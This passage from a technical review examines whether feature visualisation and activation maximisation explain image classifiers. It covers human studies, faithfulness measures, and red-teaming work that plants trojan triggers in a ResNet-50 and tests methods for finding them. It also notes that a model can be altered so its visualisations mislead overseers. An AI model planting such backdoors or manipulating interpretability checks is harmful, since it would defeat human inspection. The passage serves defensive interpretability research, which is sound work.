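This could happen even with perfect sampling. Suppose a score is 1 for any picture of a sheep and 0 for everything else, and 90% of natural images of sheep also show grass. Tilting multiplies the probability of every sheep picture by the same factor, $e^\beta$, so 90% of the sampled sheep pictures still show grass. Features that don't affect the score, such as the grass, appear in the samples as often as they accompany sheep in real photographs, and a viewer may take them for part of the explanation.

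Conversely, samples may rarely contain an unnatural cue even if it raises the score a lot. Suppose a faint, fine-grained pattern adds 10 points to the score, but only one natural image in a trillion contains it. With $\beta = 2$, tilting makes the pattern about $e^{20}$, or 485 million, times as likely relative to the same images without it. It would still appear in only about one sample in 2,000, whereas an unconstrained search over pixels would probably find it quickly.

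The same behaviour can be an advantage. In the earlier lamp detector example, a prior learned from photographs would replace the misleading black wall with an ordinary one.

Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior of natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural cues that matter to the model, and they call their approach an approximation. They reply that an explanation has to be in a form people can understand. They argue that people can inspect natural images directly, that the model learned from such images, and that translating a feature into words would lose more information. Where people cannot read the raw data, as with seismic recordings, Zhou and colleagues suggest placing the prior on something more readable, such as a reconstructed map of how fast waves travel through the ground.

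This is a good argument for pictures over prompts, but it does not help a viewer decide whether the grass matters. To find out, the viewer has to remove the grass from the picture and see whether the score falls.

The choice of prior also makes a measurable difference. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 for the same features, while another fell only from 6.78 to 6.74. A good score on the second measure is therefore little assurance that the prior suits the feature. A more direct test would be to plant an unnatural cue in the training data and check whether the sampler draws it, much like the 2016 tests with cut-up and recoloured classes. The DINOv3 study did not include such a test.

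## Whether the highest-scoring input explains ordinary behaviour

Classifiers in use receive photographs, not synthesised images, so explaining one with a maximising input assumes that whatever raises the score in that input also accounts for the scores of photographs. There is an argument for this assumption, an experiment that counts against it, and a theorem about what we can learn from a function's highest and lowest points.

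### The causal argument for optimisation

Instead of running a search, one could look through the training data for the photographs that excite a unit most. *Feature Visualization* gives examples from GoogLeNet of how this can mislead. The photographs that excited one unit most showed baseballs, while the optimised image suggested stripes. For another unit the photographs showed animal faces and the optimised image suggested snouts. The article concludes that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". Its reasoning has four steps:

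1. A photograph that excites a unit contains both what excites it and whatever usually comes with that, such as the rest of the baseball.
2. Gradient ascent changes an image only in ways that raise the unit's activation.
3. Whatever appears in the finished image therefore raises the activation.
4. The same thing therefore makes the unit respond to photographs.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. The second step holds only for a search without regularisers, so the argument is soundest for the noisy images that such a search produces, which are also the hardest for people to interpret.

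Gradient ascent adds a detail because the detail raises the activation at that moment, but later changes to the image may make it redundant. Only removing the detail from the finished image would show whether it still raises the activation.

The largest gap is between steps 3 and 4. Suppose a unit's activation is

$$s = \max(t,\, 3u),$$

where $t$ is the amount of striping in the image and $u$ the strength of some fine-grained pattern, both between 0 and 1. In photographs $t$ takes all values but $u$ never exceeds 0.05, so the pattern contributes at most 0.15 and stripes explain nearly all the differences between photographs. Now start a search from noise with $t = 0.1$ and $u = 0.1$. The pattern gives 0.3 and the stripes only 0.1, so the gradient depends on $u$ alone. The search ends at $u = 1$ with an activation of 3, and the image contains no more stripes than it did at the start.

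The optimised pattern activates the unit, and adding it to a photograph would raise the score. But it does not explain why the unit responds more to one photograph than to another.

### The processing-path test

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network to test whether a visualisation of a class shows what the network responds to in photographs of that class. If it does, a visualisation of "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, layer by layer. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to visualise the class scores of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. Each output belongs to a known class, so there is no doubt about which photographs to compare with the visualisation.

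Their measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the activations that each image produces in a layer and compares the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Because only the order counts, it does not matter that visualisations usually produce much stronger activations than photographs. An example with five invented activations:

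| Image | Activations | Ranks | Correlation with photograph A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 9, 4, 7, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 | 1 |
| Photograph B, same class | 6, 5, 8, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 | 0.9 |
| Visualisation of the class | 20, 90, 15, 60, 10 | 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 | −0.1 |

Two photographs of the same class also differ in many ways, so a good visualisation need not reach a correlation of 1. Geirhos and colleagues therefore calculated two baselines for each layer. The upper one, $w$, is the average correlation between photographs of the same class. The lower one, $d$, is the average between photographs of different classes. If $v$ is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of their class, the normalised similarity is

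$$\frac{v - d}{w - d}.$$

The score is 1 if a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another ($v = w$), and 0 if it resembles them no more than an unrelated photograph does ($v = d$). For example, the score is 0.1 when $w = 0.30$, $d = 0.20$ and $v = 0.21$.

Comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the study used ten classes drawn at random, with ten visualisations of each. It excluded photographs that the network misclassified. The normalised similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualisation of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as much as a photograph of a pizza did. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion.

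The low values in the earliest layers are not very surprising, because these layers respond to edges and colours, which photographs of one class need not share. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs there. They object to the result in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects and a useful picture of a cat should have something in common with real cats.

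To check whether any unfamiliar kind of image would do as badly, the researchers recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers lose 10 to 15% in accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled one another far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of photographs is therefore not enough to explain the result. But visualisations may be much stranger than any photograph in NINCO. That would explain why they did badly, but they would still fail to explain how the classifier responds to photographs.

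A more serious doubt is that the measure may be unfair to visualisations. It compares every channel at every position, up to 802,816 values in a layer, so the right part in the wrong place counts as a difference. It also includes activations that have no effect on the class score. Photographs of ships resemble one another partly because they share sea and sky, and a visualisation that showed only the ship would lose that similarity. Yet according to the causal argument, a visualisation should leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause. These problems probably do not explain the whole result, because an image that contained recognisable parts of a ship should still have been closer to photographs of ships than to photographs of pizzas.

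The test covered one network and one method of visualisation. Görgün and colleagues plotted the activations of ResNet-50's last hidden layer for five breeds of dog. Images made with Fourier-based methods all fell on one spot, away from the photographs of any breed, so even late layers in that network can treat these images and photographs differently. Images made with DeepInversion fell among the photographs of the right breed, although it was hard to recognise a dog in them. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) found that nearly blank images could match a target in modern vision encoders about as well as real photographs did, and that blending the nearly blank images with the photographs often made the match worse.

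### What a pass would mean

Geirhos and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy visualisation. If a unit responds only to grass and every cow in the training data stands on grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Real photographs that excite the unit also pass, since they are ordinary inputs, but they can mislead a viewer in the same way, which is the problem optimisation was supposed to solve.

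VITAL matches certain layers to photographs by design, so a high similarity in those layers would mainly show that the matching had worked. The same difficulty arises with saliency maps and related methods. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) compares activations layer by layer to see whether the network processes a modified image much as it did the original. It also adds a separate intervention, because similar activations do not by themselves identify the cause of a decision.

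### The impossibility theorem

A better search might pass the test, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether any method based on the highest and lowest points of a function can come with a guarantee. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who understands a function $f$ can predict its value $f(x)$ for a new input $x$, at least roughly.
2. A visualisation supplies only the inputs at which $f$ is highest and lowest, and its values there.
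3. Many functions share these extremes and differ elsewhere.
4. So no rule for reading visualisations can guarantee good predictions.

The second premise is generous to the method, because it assumes that the search finds the true extremes and not just local ones.

If the values of $f$ lie between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, a reader who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

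The proof needs only two functions of one input between 0 and 1. Both are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The function $f_1$ stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The function $f_2$ climbs to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. A reader who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction $g$ for both. At $x = 0.5$,

$$|f_1 - g| + |f_2 - g| \ge |f_1 - f_2| = 1,$$

so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5, half the range, for one of them. The flat stretches leave several points tied for highest or lowest, but a slight slope would break the ties and hardly change the result.

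Both functions consist of straight pieces and never fall as $x$ increases, and a small neural network can compute either. Knowing that a function has any of these properties is therefore no help. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of such assumptions:

| What the reader knows about the function | Can the reader predict its exact value? | Its value to within any chosen error? | Whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest value? |
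|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises the expected loss on some data | No | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It is monotone: raising an input never lowers it, or never raises it | No | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never bends downwards | No | No | No |
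| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that, apart from some special cases, for every function of that kind there is another with the same extremes for which the reader's rule fails. Some assumptions still help a little. For example, if the function is convex, the error that no rule can avoid falls from half the range to a quarter.

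A limit on the slope helps more. If the function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and its slope cannot exceed 1, it must be the straight line $f(x) = x$. With a limit of 2, both functions from the proof are possible again. Adversarial training tends to produce networks with gentler slopes, so we may be able to infer more about the rest of such a network's behaviour from its extremes.

The row for linear functions with several inputs is perhaps the most surprising. Take two pixels with brightness $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and the functions

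$$f_1 = 0.9a + 0.1b, \qquad f_2 = 0.1a + 0.9b.$$

Both functions are lowest at $(0, 0)$, where the value is 0, and highest at $(1, 1)$, where it is 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at $(1, 0)$ the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1, so any single prediction based on the visualisation is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. A viewer sees two bright pixels and cannot tell that one counts nine times as much as the other.

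Geirhos and colleagues state in their proof that the extremes determine a linear function of two inputs whenever its lowest point is $(0, 0)$. This example shows that this isn't always true, so the problem affects slightly more functions than the proof allows. For a linear function of any number of pixels, the extremes give the sign of each weight and the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, that is 150,528 signs and one sum.

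Adding a regulariser can make the search recover the weights. Maximising $f - 0.5(a^2 + b^2)$ gives $(0.9, 0.1)$ for the first function and $(0.1, 0.9)$ for the second, which match their weights exactly. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could make linear functions predictable. With a deep network, this works only within the region where the score is roughly linear, and that region may not contain any photographs.

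### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem is a worst-case result, which guarantees that a misleading counterpart exists but not that training would ever produce it. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that training could easily learn. How often training does learn such functions is unknown, and answering that would require a much better theory of which functions it tends to find. A reader's predictions may therefore be good for most real networks, but the reader cannot know in advance which networks are the exceptions. The worst case matters most where someone has a reason to mislead, because a developer can alter a model so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. In one of Geirhos and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

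If the theory applies to typical networks, units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from photographs that strongly activated the unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People in an earlier experiment had tended to interpret a unit better when its gradient turned less in the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). However, a measure of how far the whole search strayed from a straight line showed no relation to interpretability (correlation 0.02). The researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

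Another objection is that users know much more than the extremes. They know the name of the class, can look at the training photographs, and know that the classifier is usually right. This knowledge helps them predict scores, and the theorem does not apply to someone who has it. But most of it would help just as much without a visualisation. Anyone can predict that an accurate classifier will give a photograph of a banana a high score for "banana". To be worth using, visualisations have to help where such knowledge is not enough. In Waterbirds, for example, the training photographs fit both a classifier that relies on the birds and one that relies on the backgrounds, so a user who knows the data still has to find out which one they have. Experiments with people can measure how much the visualisation adds.

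The objection that seems strongest to many practitioners is that a visualisation can be useful for suggesting a hypothesis, even if it doesn't predict how a unit behaves. *Feature Visualization* presents the method as one of several building blocks. Someone who sees stripes in the visualisation where the photographs showed baseballs can collect pictures of striped shirts and check whether the unit responds. The theorem doesn't rule out this use, because the unit's response to the shirts tests the hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with real examples.

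This is a reasonable defence, but accepting it means that a visualisation used in this way is no longer an explanation, and that a cue's absence from the picture is not evidence that the classifier does not use it. The method also has to be judged against easier sources of hypotheses, such as the training photographs.

### Measures of faithfulness

Researchers have tried to replace such arguments with a score for each visualisation method, but they disagree on what it should measure. In *IntActEval*, Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) call a visualisation faithful if it activates its target strongly. They record the activation after every step of the search, plot it against the number of steps, and score the method by the area under the curve.

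The tests used seven convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each search ran for 250 steps to maximise the average activation of the last convolutional layer. Gathers and colleagues compared plain gradient ascent with four variants: one added random noise at every step, one shifted and rotated the image, one blurred it and suppressed weak pixels, and one combined the previous two. The noise variant came first on five networks, and plain gradient ascent came first on the other two. The combined variant, which had the most regularisation, came last overall. Adversarial training made no significant difference to the scores.

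This ranking follows largely from the definition, since regularisers usually lower the activation a search reaches. The score also depends on how fast the search raises the activation. If one search records activations of 0, 8, 10 and 10 and another records 0, 2, 6 and 10, the areas under their curves are 23 and 13, even if both end with the same image.

Gathers and colleagues also say that photographs from the data set are less faithful than synthesised images because they cannot produce such large activations. But photographs automatically pass the processing-path test, which measures how closely the network's processing of an image resembles its processing of normal inputs. Ranking pictures by activation therefore gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by this test, and only the test has much bearing on ordinary behaviour.

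The noisiest images scored highest, and Gathers and colleagues infer that the networks learned to use noise as a feature in their decisions. The experiment does not establish this, because its target was the average of a whole layer rather than a class score. A pattern can also raise an activation in synthesised images without affecting any decision about a photograph, as in the example of the stripes.

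Other measures also have problems. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls each of the three automatic measures used to test MACO insufficient on its own. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) examined scores for explanations of single units. These scores typically check whether a unit described as detecting dogs is active on images labelled "dog". Many common scores did not change even after massive changes to the labels, so they cannot distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

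*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström et al., 2025) proposes GEF, a general measure based on how well distortions of a model correspond to distortions of its explanations. The paper applies GEF to feature visualisation, sparse autoencoders and several other methods. Such a measure could detect an explanation that stays the same when the model changes.

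The most direct check is still to change a photograph. If a unit responds to stripes rather than baseballs, painting out the stripes should lower its activation more than painting out an equally large part of the ball, and adding stripes to a plain shirt should raise it. The result does not depend on how natural the visualisation looks or how high it scores. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asking people to predict which of two patches, when covered, would change a unit's activation more.

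## Whether the images help people predict and debug a classifier

A synthesised image may be useful even if the network processes it strangely, as long as people who have seen it understand the network better than people who have not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, defines two measures of this:

$$\text{explanation utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

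$$\text{debugging utility} = P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

People often guess well without an explanation, so its benefit is the difference between their accuracy with and without it. If they answer 68% of two-choice questions correctly with an explanation and 60% without one, the explanation adds 8 percentage points, even though 68% is 18 points above chance.

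### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of hidden units in GoogLeNet. Participants had to choose which of two photographs strongly activated a unit. The photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible. In one condition, participants first saw nine other images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, all made with the method in *Feature Visualization*. In another, these images were ImageNet photographs, and in a third, participants saw no such images.

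Ten people took part in the first experiment. A second, with 23 people, also varied how many images they saw.

| Images shown beforehand | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strongest, second experiment | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

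The margins are two standard errors. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants who saw no images beforehand did little better. Synthetic images therefore helped, but photographs helped more. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline. With photographs, participants were also more confident in their correct answers and gave them about 3.7 seconds sooner. A few participants found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret.

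People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who did not, so inexperience does not explain the gap. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher for units picked because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain it either.

One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but someone who has seen nine baseballs can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the ball or to its stitching. Supporters of optimisation say that it separates the cause of a response from features that merely accompany it, but this task hardly tests whether it does.

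### Covering part of a photograph

The occlusion test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* removes the shortcut by using the same photograph for both choices:

1. Take a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet.
2. Cover it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels and measure the unit's activation for every position of the square.
3. Keep the copy with the lowest activation and the copy with the highest.
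4. Show both copies to a participant and ask which one activates the unit more.

Participants need to know which part of the photograph matters to answer well. The test covered 18 units, with 50 crowd workers in each condition. Accuracy was 68 ± 4% with synthetic images and 60 ± 3% with none. It was about as high with photographs (66% to 67%) as with synthetic images, and also with a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

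Two simple rules that ignore the unit reached 63%. One was to choose the copy that left the main object visible, and the other was to choose the copy in which the square hid the more uniform area. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

The synthetic images gave people some causal information, but no detectable advantage over photographs. The square may have been too large to reveal an advantage. It covers about a sixth of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, so it can easily hide a dog's eyes and much of the rest of its face. When it hides both, knowing which of them matters would not help.

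Images from a better synthesis method might also help people more. Fel and colleagues found that MACO images raised the odds of a correct answer on the same task 2.5-fold, which would take accuracy from 60% to 79%. However, none of their four conditions showed participants photographs that strongly activate the network, so we can't tell from this study whether MACO images work better than such photographs.

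### Larger and newer networks

There was some reason to hope that networks larger than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, would be easier to interpret, because a network with more units has less need for any one unit to respond to several unrelated things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph choice task with nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

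None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. When shown photographs as explanations, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though slightly less often for the newest designs than for the oldest. The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so. For the other seven networks, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did.

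One of the nine networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the earlier argument by Engstrom and colleagues that robust training makes such images clearer. Even for this network, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to newer networks, because other researchers had developed the synthesis method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each unit, but not every other setting. This could explain why synthetic images did worse on newer networks, but not why photographs did no better on them.

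The most worrying result came when the researchers used less extreme test photographs for two of the networks. The new photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so they still activated it more than nearly all others do. Accuracy fell sharply when the explanations were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. This fits the argument that a function's extremes reveal little about the rest of its range. People who do well on the original task may have learned to recognise the inputs that activate a unit most strongly without understanding how it responds to others.

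### Guessing by elimination

Even the scores on the easy version are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that participants can find the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two test photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret, with 83% of answers right against 80% for ViT-B/32, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order.

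Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that didn't offer participants a wrong answer to rule out. Participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, and the analysis included 377 participants.

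A click scored 50 if the chosen spot was no more active than the picture's average, and 100 if it was the most active spot. The median score was 86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size. People can therefore learn roughly where a feature will be active from this kind of display. Every participant saw all three kinds of evidence, so the experiment does not show how much the synthetic image contributed.

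Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained without labels, but for that model their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least with one another. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask raters only how clear a shared concept looks, as the EnergyDPS study did with people and AI models.

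Researchers look for alternatives to large human experiments partly because they are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a cheaper way to have crowd workers judge explanations of units in vision networks. It reduced the estimated cost of comparing five explanation methods from $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations came first in that comparison by a sizeable margin.

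### Faults planted on purpose

Predicting the activation of a hidden unit is still some way from finding a fault in a classifier. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested the latter by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault was a trojan, an association between a trigger and a wrong class. There were four of each kind:

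| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into a photograph | A smiley face makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | The texture of jellybeans makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in a photograph | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | 31–43% |

To plant a patch or style fault, the researchers added the trigger to about one in 3,000 training photographs and changed their labels. For natural objects, they changed only the labels of about one in 1,500 photographs that already contained the object. After two more passes through the training data, the network had learned the faults, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by 2.9 percentage points.

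The researchers then tried nine synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Four were versions of activation maximisation. They maximised either the class score or hidden units that contribute to it, by optimising either Fourier coefficients or the weights of a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The other five mostly searched for patches that make the classifier mistake photographs of other things for the chosen class.

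For each method, 100 people saw ten images per fault and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method reached an average of 50% correct. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. They did best, at 49% according to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, but their lead was not statistically significant. None of the methods successfully revealed the style triggers.

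Results for activation maximisation depended heavily on the constraint. Images that maximised the class score were among the most helpful when made with the small network, and among the least helpful when made with Fourier coefficients, the method behind many of the best-known feature visualisations. Maximising the activation of hidden units worked less well than maximising the class score, probably because it produced many images of features unrelated to the fault.

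This tests usefulness better than judging the images by their appearance does. A beautiful, realistic picture of a cicada would do well with raters and on most automatic measures of image quality, but it would not help anyone discover the fork. Because the researchers planted the correct answer, they can count a convincing but wrong explanation as a failure. Finding the answer also reveals an input that makes the network go wrong, which is what someone checking a classifier needs to know.

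The test is easier than real debugging in some ways. Participants chose from eight options that included the right answer, whereas an engineer would not know what to look for. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers very strongly. But the test covered only 12 faults, and Casper and colleagues caution that failing it is not necessarily strong evidence that a method has no value.

Debugging utility also requires a repair, so naming a trigger is not enough. In the earlier Waterbirds experiment, the words DEXTER found helped to retrain the classifier. But the experiment did not include a comparison with people who only looked through the training photographs, so it does not give a debugging utility as the formula defines it.

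### Why a class image can miss the fault

On the podcast AXRP (2023), the host Daniel Filan questioned whether one should expect synthesis to find planted faults. If 1% of the training pictures labelled "dog" showed his grinning face, an input classified as "dog" would still usually be a picture of a dog, so a search for "dog" that produced a dog would be working correctly.

The objection is reasonable for plain activation maximisation. Suppose a cicada adds 12 points to the class score for "cicada", a fork adds 8, and the picture has room for only one object. The search will produce an image of a cicada and leave out the fork, even though adding a fork would be enough to change the label of many photographs to "cicada".

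Searching for a patch changes the problem. The search pastes the patch $\delta$ into photographs $x$ of other things, with a random position and random distortions $\tau$, and maximises the average log-probability of the chosen class $c$:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\left[\log p_c\big(x \text{ with } \tau(\delta) \text{ pasted in}\big)\right].$$

Optimising a patch shows what can override the rest of a photograph, but the best patch might still be a small picture of a cicada. One remedy is to penalise patches that look like the class itself. In the example, a 6-point penalty for resembling a cicada lowers the cicada patch's score from 12 to 6, so the fork patch scores highest, with 8.

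Entrants in a later competition on the same network used this idea. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record for helping people recognise the 12 faults. The team trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label without resembling the target class. Another team, Tagade and Rumbelow, used a method much closer to ordinary activation maximisation. They found that maximising the class score tended to hide the triggers behind the stronger features of the class, so they switched to a different objective, which only partly solved the problem.

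The competition also had four secret faults, which entrants could look for by any means. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson each found all four, and Tagade and Rumbelow found three. Nicolson's method makes no images. It measures how sensitive a class score is to concepts given as words, and lists the concepts that affect the faulty network but not a clean one. People can therefore find such faults without synthetic images, although those checking a real classifier seldom have a clean copy for comparison. All the entrants still had difficulty with style triggers.

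### What photographs cannot show

Casper replied to Filan that synthesis needs no data set. Looking through the photographs that activate a unit most requires an existing collection, and it can't reveal a trigger that none of the photographs contain. The experiments in which photographs did better used test images from ImageNet, so they could not measure this advantage of synthesis.

This is the strongest practical argument for synthetic images, but the planted faults do not fully test it, because none of the nine methods showed people the photographs with the highest class scores. Those photographs would probably not help people find a fault triggered by a smiley face that appears in no ordinary photograph. But ImageNet does contain photographs of forks, and the network classified many of them as cicadas, so someone who looked through them might have noticed the pattern.

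Showing photographs and synthetic images together has not yet proved much better than showing one kind, and in the occlusion test the mixture did no better than either kind alone. Using synthetic images to decide which photographs to look at is a more promising way to combine them.

One of the two new methods that Casper and colleagues tested, called SNAFUE, does this in four steps:

1. Synthesise patches that make the classifier mistake one class for another.
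2. Record the activations that these patches produce in the last hidden layer.
3. Search about 265,000 pieces of real photographs for the 300 with the most similar activations, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class.
4. Paste each of the 300 into photographs of the first class and keep the ten that change the prediction most.

The last step provides a check that synthetic images lack. The method helped with the planted faults and also found unplanted ones in a ResNet-18. For example, adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make the network classify it as a carton, and adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could make it classify the bicycle as a tricycle. Across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9% of the selected pieces caused the intended mistake at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from photographs of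 the target class.

Unrelated classes were much harder to confuse. In a test relevant to self-driving cars, the researchers looked for pieces of photographs that would make the network mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights. Only one piece in 1,000 succeeded at least half the time, although the synthetic patches usually did. The patches therefore reveal a real weakness, but ordinary objects seldom trigger it.

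## Counterfactuals, disagreement and attribution: objectives that ask other questions

A search for a patch that makes a network mislabel other photographs has a different objective from activation maximisation, and it can reveal faults that a class image does not show. Other objectives differ from activation maximisation even more. In the table, $x$ is a given photograph, $x'$ is the image that the search may change, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $f$ and $g$ are two classifiers. The activation of unit $i$ is $h_i$, and $h_\ell$ is the vector of all activations in layer $\ell$.

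| Method | What it computes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | $\max_{x'} \; S_c(x') - \lambda R(x')$ | Which input gives class $c$ the highest score? |
| Counterfactual | $\min_{x'} \; d(x', x)$ such that $x'$ falls in class $c$ | What is the smallest change to this photograph that puts it in class $c$? |
| Feature accentuation | $\max_{x'} \; h_i(x') - \lambda \lVert h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x) \rVert$ | What does unit $i$ respond to in this photograph? |
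| Disagreement objective | $\max_{x'} \; p_c^f(x') - p_c^g(x')$ | Which input does $f$ assign to class $c$ while $g$ does not? |
| Attribution | Shares $A_i$, often with $\sum_i A_i = S_c(x)$ | How much does each part of this photograph contribute to the score? |

### From a given input to the class boundary

The two dog breeds from the earlier example show how much the choice matters. Their scores were $S_1 = 3a + b$ and $S_2 = 3a - b$, where $a$ stands for fur and $b$ for how upright the ears are. A dog at $(1, -0.5)$ has plenty of fur and slightly drooping ears. It scores 2.5 for the first breed and 3.5 for the second, so the classifier assigns it to the second.

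The two scores are equal wherever $b = 0$, and the nearest such point is $(1, 0)$. The counterfactual therefore raises the ears by 0.5, or slightly more to cross the boundary, and leaves the fur unchanged. Activation maximisation for the first breed, with the length of the input fixed at 1 as before, ends at $(0.95, 0.32)$ from almost any start, so its result contains no information about this dog. Plain gradient ascent from the dog to the boundary also misses the nearest point. It moves in the direction $(3, 1)$ and arrives at $(2.5, 0)$, having changed the fur three times as much as the ears.

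In practice, most methods replace the strict condition with a penalty and maximise

$$\log p_c(x') - \lambda \, \lVert x' - x \rVert^2.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ then decides whether the search reaches the boundary at all:

| $\lambda$ | Where the search ends | Probability of the first breed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $(1, -0.20)$ | 0.40 |
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | $(1, 0.53)$ | 0.74 |

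The fur stays the same in every row because it cancels out of the probability. A counterfactual depends only on the classifier's predictions, so it avoids the arbitrariness that Srinivas and Fleuret found in individual class scores.

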